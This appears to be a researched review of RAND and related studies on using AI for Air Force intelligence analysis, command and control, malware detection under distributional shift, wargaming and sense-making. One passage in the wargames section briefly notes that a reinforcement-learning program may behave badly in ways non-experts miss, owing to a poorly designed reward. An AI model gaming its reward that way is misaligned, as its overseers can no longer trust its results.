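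Alkire and colleagues were cautious about full automation. They drew on a 2015 RAND study with Menthe as first author, which does not appear on RAND's public list of Menthe's work. Menthe's team had urged the Air Force to "invest in technologies that help analysts do more" instead of copying what analysts already did well. The team thought software could already detect vehicles in good conditions but would not classify them in crowded scenes until after 2025. Trust was also a problem, because people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a colleague's, and if they then check all its decisions, they lose much of the time it saved.

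The 2016 team also wanted analysts to be able to build and alter their own tools, since nobody can predict what the next conflict will require. An imagery analyst, Senior Airman Zane Wright, had already created one for sharing intelligence with coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. The team had presented its work to the Air Force in August 2015. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sifting Through The Data Stacks*, Lieutenant General Robert Otto, who had commissioned the work, said publicly the next month that the DCGS had to embrace machine learning and data tagging, though he may already have held that view.

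### Artificial intelligence for the DCGS

The Air Force's intelligence staff then asked RAND how new tools, including artificial intelligence, could help the DCGS. RAND responded in January 2021 with the two-volume *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis*. According to the report, analysts had to process everything the sensors collected, which left them less time for harder questions, and their databases made it difficult to find what they needed. The problem was the same as in 2012, but the team was now worried about the thinking that analysts had no time to do.

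Menthe was first author of the second, technical volume, with ten coauthors. Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021) did case studies of analytic problems in past operations and assessed technologies and good practice in introducing them. They judged each technology by whether it would make the DCGS more effective, efficient and agile, and better at using its people. Their main finding was that artificial intelligence and machine learning would not solve the problem alone. The Air Force would also have to introduce them properly and pair them with analysts who had the right skills and training. The aim was for the technology to take over routine tasks so that analysts could do the larger strategic work that the 2018 National Defense Strategy called for.

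Two months later, Jean-Charles Ledé, an adviser at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that artificial intelligence in the DCGS had increased analysts' "data production" tenfold. According to Breaking Defense's *Some ‘Quick Wins,’ But Air Force Struggles With AI* (2021), he added that one cell of analysts had produced more in three months than the rest of the Air Force had in a year. These figures measure output, so they have the same weakness as counting hours of surveillance. They don't show whether commanders learned anything more useful or whether analysts spent the time they saved on harder problems.

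Ledé also said that the Air Force did not know how to extend such "quick wins" across the service. Part of the difficulty was the DCGS itself, which the Air Force had patched together from separate software for different aircraft. That month the Air Force gave Raytheon a five-year, $178 million contract to help move the system to an open architecture, which makes it easier to add new tools. AFCEA's *In Vast Oceans of Data, AI Extracts the Pearls* reported that Air Force researchers were developing deep learning for the system during the changeover. In 2025 Warren and colleagues were still studying what the service would need for artificial intelligence to help with sense-making.

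## What did the studies of artificial intelligence find?

Software that picks out vehicles in aerial pictures usually has to learn from many examples in which someone has already marked the vehicles. Collecting good examples is a serious obstacle to automated target recognition, the military's name for this kind of software. RAND's *Operationally Relevant Artificial Training for Machine Learning* (2020), which Menthe co-wrote, explored whether developers could train the software on realistic, high-resolution artificial images instead.

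An artificial image comes with perfect labels, because whoever places a virtual missile launcher in a virtual field knows exactly where it is. The same launcher can appear in snow, at dusk or half under a tree without anyone having to photograph it. But the software may learn something peculiar to the artificial pictures, such as unnaturally clean edges, and then miss real launchers.

Researchers were still working on this problem six years later. In *Generating Synthetic Image Data with Blender to Address Data Scarcity*, Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen (2026) attribute the shortage of pictures of military vehicles to secrecy and cost. They combine a limited set of real images with artificial ones made in Blender, a 3D graphics program, varying the models, lighting and camera angles. Their aim is more modest than avoiding the collection of real pictures altogether.

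### From chess to air campaigns

In 2019 the Air Force Research Laboratory asked RAND's Project AIR FORCE (PAF) how artificial intelligence (AI) could help with command and control (C2). AI programs had beaten the best human players at several difficult games, and the Pentagon often cited such technology as promising for war. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) examined how closely the work of a headquarters resembles those games. Menthe was the second of nine authors. The team gave the Air Force its results in March 2020, before large language models came into general use.

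The Air Operations Center, the headquarters that plans and directs an air campaign, had plenty of work to automate. It had more than 700 technical requirements. About 44 per cent involved creating or changing something, such as an attack plan, while the rest involved only storing something or passing it on. The standard planning cycle took 72 hours, which was often too slow. In the 1991 Gulf War, 20 to 40 per cent of sorties changed between planning and execution.

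The team identified ten features that make a problem hard and rated ten games and ten C2 processes on each, from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). They interviewed serving officers and other military experts for the C2 ratings. The averages below are calculated from the team's ratings.

| Source of difficulty | Games | C2 processes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast pace | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Conditions that change | 0 | 2.3 |
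| Many possible situations and actions | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Interlocking subproblems | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Scarce data | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Noise and clutter | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Actions with unpredictable results | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Unclear goals | 0 | 1.1 |
| Missing information | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| High stakes | 0.1 | 2.8 |

Games were about as complex as command and control (C2), partly because planners can ignore much detail. A cruise missile flies through continuous space, but its planner only has to set waypoints. Games and C2 differ more in things like data and stakes. A chess program can play itself millions of times, but the services have no simulator for personnel recovery (rescuing people such as downed pilots) and only dozens of past cases. The median game had two or three of the ten difficulties, and the median C2 process had nine.

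Walsh and colleagues also rated ten AI systems for eight capabilities: computational efficiency, data efficiency, soundness (the system returns only valid answers), optimality (it finds the best one), robustness, learning, explainability and assuredness (an expert can establish that it works as intended). No system had all eight. The four systems that learned averaged 0 for assuredness and 0.8 for data efficiency, compared with 3.3 and 3.7 for the six that did not. The six did worse on computational efficiency.

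The team invited 50 AI researchers to an online panel to rate how important each capability is for coping with each difficulty, a total of 80 combinations. The panellists then discussed one another's answers and could revise their own. The final median rating was in the "extremely important" range for 36 combinations. Robustness was rated extremely important for nine of the ten difficulties and assuredness for seven, so the team recommended investing in both.

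### A score that prefers the weaker chess player

An analyst scores a system for a task by multiplying the task's rating for each difficulty by the system's rating for each capability, then adding up the 36 results. For example, chess rates 3 for pace, and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, rates 3 for computational efficiency, so that combination adds 9 points to the score.

AlphaZero scores 33 in total, compared with 85 for alpha-beta pruning, a much older search method that skips lines of play that cannot change the decision. The team acknowledged that AlphaZero is the stronger player, but replied that their method is for judging AI in the real world, where people need to understand and verify a system. When they raised the stakes of chess to the maximum, the gap grew, with alpha-beta pruning scoring 149 and AlphaZero 61.

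That is a reasonable defence if the task is an air campaign. But the score adds up desirable properties without measuring how well a system does the job, and a high rating for one property can hide a fatal weakness in another. The team compared two ways of producing a master air attack plan, which matches aircraft to missions. A mixed-integer program, which looks for the mathematically best plan, scored 176 despite getting 0 for computational efficiency, though its plan would be useless if it arrived after the aircraft should have taken off. A "greedy" method, which takes the best available option at each step without looking ahead, scored 199, mainly because it is fast.

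Walsh and colleagues acknowledged several limits. Their ratings are expert judgements, all 36 combinations carry the same weight, and a task can become harder or easier depending on which side has the initiative.

As a first step, they suggested using AI for C2 processes with fewer of the difficulties, or for only the suitable parts of a larger process, with people doing the rest. Adding up the ratings gives a rough idea of which processes those might be. Planning a Tomahawk cruise missile's route totals 14 out of a possible 40, one point more than the card game bridge. Nuclear retargeting totals 27, the most of any process. In the second volume, Walsh and colleagues tried the approach on air attack planning, sensor management and personnel recovery. They used the computer game StarCraft II as a test environment for sensor management.

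The team also wanted the Air Force to measure more than accuracy. A program can work as designed without improving anyone's decisions, or it can improve them in a trial but be too hard to maintain. Mission results alone are a poor measure because they depend on the weather and the enemy as well as the quality of the plan. The 2018 study of Pacific headquarters had the same problem in quantifying what commanders' decisions contribute.

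### Data with a shelf life

For its next large project on the subject, the Air Force asked PAF to consider what AI cannot do, and the team published its answer in five volumes in 2024. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Menthe, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarises the series and lists Menthe first of ten authors. The other four volumes cover cybersecurity, predictive maintenance, wargames and mission planning, which RAND says were chosen to show different kinds of limits.

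In the cybersecurity volume, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied distributional shift, a difference between the data developers used to train a system and the data it processes in use. Menthe was the last of five authors. The team examined two common uses of AI, detecting network intrusions and identifying malware. Distributional shift is likely in both, because attackers have a strong reason to change their methods once defenders recognise the old ones. The team found it in the datasets for both tasks and concluded that it can significantly limit AI's performance on them.

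They recommended two kinds of test. One divides a dataset into segments to see how performance changes over time. In a hypothetical example, a detector trained on January's files catches 98 per cent of February's malware, 94 per cent of April's and 85 per cent of July's. An organisation can use these figures to estimate the detector's decay rate. If it needs to catch at least 90 per cent, it should completely retrain the detector by about the end of May.

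The other is a standard statistical check such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples, for instance the sizes of January's files and July's. At every possible size *x*, the test takes the share of each month's files that are no larger than *x*, and it reports the biggest gap between the two shares:

*D* = max |*F*(January, *x*) − *F*(July, *x*)|

*D* ranges from 0, when the samples match exactly, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. The test can give an early warning because it does not require knowing which files were malicious. However, it can miss a shift that matters. If attackers start making malware the same size as ordinary files, the overall distribution of sizes may barely change while the detector gets much worse. Steier and colleagues recommended using the test in addition to segmentation.

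The obvious remedy is to train only on recent data, but having less data limits how good the system can become. Frequent retraining also takes computing power, and the team wrote mainly for large organisations that have it, such as headquarters.

Target recognition has the same weakness. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reported on an experimental program trained to look for a single surface-to-air missile. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, it performed well in perfect conditions and failed badly in a new setting. Later models have far more varied training data, which should help with unfamiliar backgrounds but helps less against an opponent who studies the detector and adapts.

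### Wargames, spare parts and missions

Progress in game-playing AI had led advocates to suggest that the technology could make wargames more effective or extend them to new problems. In the volume on wargames, Geist, Frank and Menthe (2024) assessed the limits of that idea and looked for investments that might be worthwhile. The 2021 study, on which Geist and Menthe had also worked, illustrates the difficulty. The rules of chess determine what follows from a move, but in many wargames a human umpire has to decide, for example, whether a blockade makes a government back down, and there may be no past case that settles the question.

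Language models have since taken over some of the umpire's work because, unlike a chess program, they can read a player's written orders and describe a plausible result. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), AI cut the time for these rulings from hours to minutes in the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints exercises. Quick rulings can still be unrealistic, and players who get many such rulings may learn the wrong lesson more thoroughly. The US Army has also tried generative AI in planning events and command exercises. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call its true effect on human thinking and decisions "unexplored".

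Menthe was not an author of the two remaining volumes. In the one on maintenance, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) advised the Air Force to use AI to analyse why parts fail, but not to decide which spares each depot should send to each base. The AI of the time needed a lot of data, and dividing the failure records among many depots and bases would leave too little for each place to learn from. For mission planning, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues looked at reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying to earn rewards. People who do not know the subject may not notice when the program is behaving badly, so they cannot design a suitable reward. Collecting more data would address the shortage in maintenance but not this problem.

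### Putting the pieces together

The 2025 report on sense-making by Warren and colleagues, with Menthe second of ten authors, was the latest title on RAND's list of his work as of July 2026. The team mapped where the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, makes sense of intelligence, who does it and what they use. The team then identified the most significant challenges, assessed how AI could address them and proposed options. They think other organisations that do sense-making could use the same approach.

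Much of the advice concerns what the Air Force needs before an algorithm can help. The team wanted it to build its datasets carefully and attach the right metadata, such as when and where a sensor recorded the data. This supports "object-based production", in which analysts organise intelligence around a thing, such as a particular missile launcher, instead of filing it by source. If a radar image, an intercepted signal and a video clip all concern one launcher, software needs reliable times and places to connect them. With poor metadata, it may report three launchers, or treat two separate launchers as one.

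Warren and colleagues also argued that analysts can and should anticipate how an AI system will fail, even if they don't follow the mathematics. An analyst who knows that a system was trained mostly on pictures of desert can be more careful with its results for a forest. The change from desert to forest is another case of distributional shift, which users as well as engineers should watch for.

The team saw a continuing role for expert systems, an older form of AI that applies rules and facts supplied by people. A rule might be that a certain radar normally travels with a certain launcher, so finding one is a reason to look for the other. In the 2021 ratings, systems that did not learn were generally easier to explain and check and needed less data, which helps explain their appeal. Their weakness is that somebody has to keep the rules up to date, and an enemy who discovers the rule about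 the radar can move it separately from the launcher.

The team compared options for adopting AI and distinguished between AI that disrupts existing work and AI that does not. They expected the Air Force to need the disruptive kind eventually, and advised it to prepare by adopting less disruptive tools early. They were also concerned about "tool fatigue", and advised the units that run ISR and air operations to be selective, prefer tools that fit the way people already work, and insist that new tools reduce the need for training support.

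This is in some tension with the 2012 study of drone video, which had proposed reorganising the crews, because a tool chosen to fit the present crew may make the present arrangement harder to change. Small steps probably build skill and confidence. Whether they also prepare an organisation for a large change is less certain, and depends on somebody planning that change in the meantime. The team recommended that the intelligence wings, their Space Force counterparts and the department's chief data and AI officer draw up a shared road map, which could serve that purpose.

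Warren and colleagues worked through the risks of an imaginary AI system to show what an organisation should consider before adopting one. They recommended assessing every proposed tool early, for instance under social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability headings. For a tool that matches sightings of vehicles from different sensors, a purely technical review would cover how often the matches are right. A wider review would also cover whether analysts will trust the tool, what they will do if an enemy cuts their connection to it, and who will pay for retraining it when the enemy buys new vehicles.

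The team warned that analysts could lose skills that AI takes over. They wanted the chief data and AI officer to plan for this, possibly by creating datasets for analysts to practise recognising useful information themselves.

### How the advice compares with later evidence

The US Army War College's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, which covers events up to September 2025, gives a good example of a failure that users could anticipate. Donovan, a generative AI tool, could not calculate, so when users asked how long a unit would take to move, its answer was a guess based on its data. It was also poor at reasoning about geography. A planner who knows this can work out the movement times separately. Language models that can run ordinary software can do such calculations properly, so a list of expected failures needs updating whenever the tool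 changes. Procurement rules limited what Donovan's vendor could do to fix such problems.

But knowing how a system fails may not be enough. *From Reliability to Fit*, also from the Army War College, describes automation bias, the habit of trusting a generally reliable system even after learning that it sometimes fails. It cites Zerilli and colleagues' argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. If so, the advice to anticipate errors will be hardest to follow with the most reliable tools. The same work warns that lost skills may be too difficult to regain by the time people need them, which supports practicing regularly rather than retraining after a failure.

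*Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI*, a June 2026 article in a CIA journal, raises a different concern, which is that software producing one fluent account could discourage people from comparing rival interpretations and airing dissent. The article treats both as part of sense-making, which is broader than finding and tracking targets. It is less convincing when it asserts that AI cannot think. In support, it reports how a language model answers when asked whether it can reason, but a model's description of itself is weak evidence of what it can do.

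Other work supports the team's caution about buying tools for their speed. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, appeared a month after the sense-making report and urged commanders to weigh their enthusiasm for AI against its limitations. According to the foreword to the US Army study *Fighting with Data* (2026), the value of AI in command depends on more than handling extra data or speeding up staff work. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and colleagues recommend that the US military look for ways to use AI in deception, among other things. An opponent can do the same, and may deliberately make the data that reach an Air Force analyst differ from the training data.
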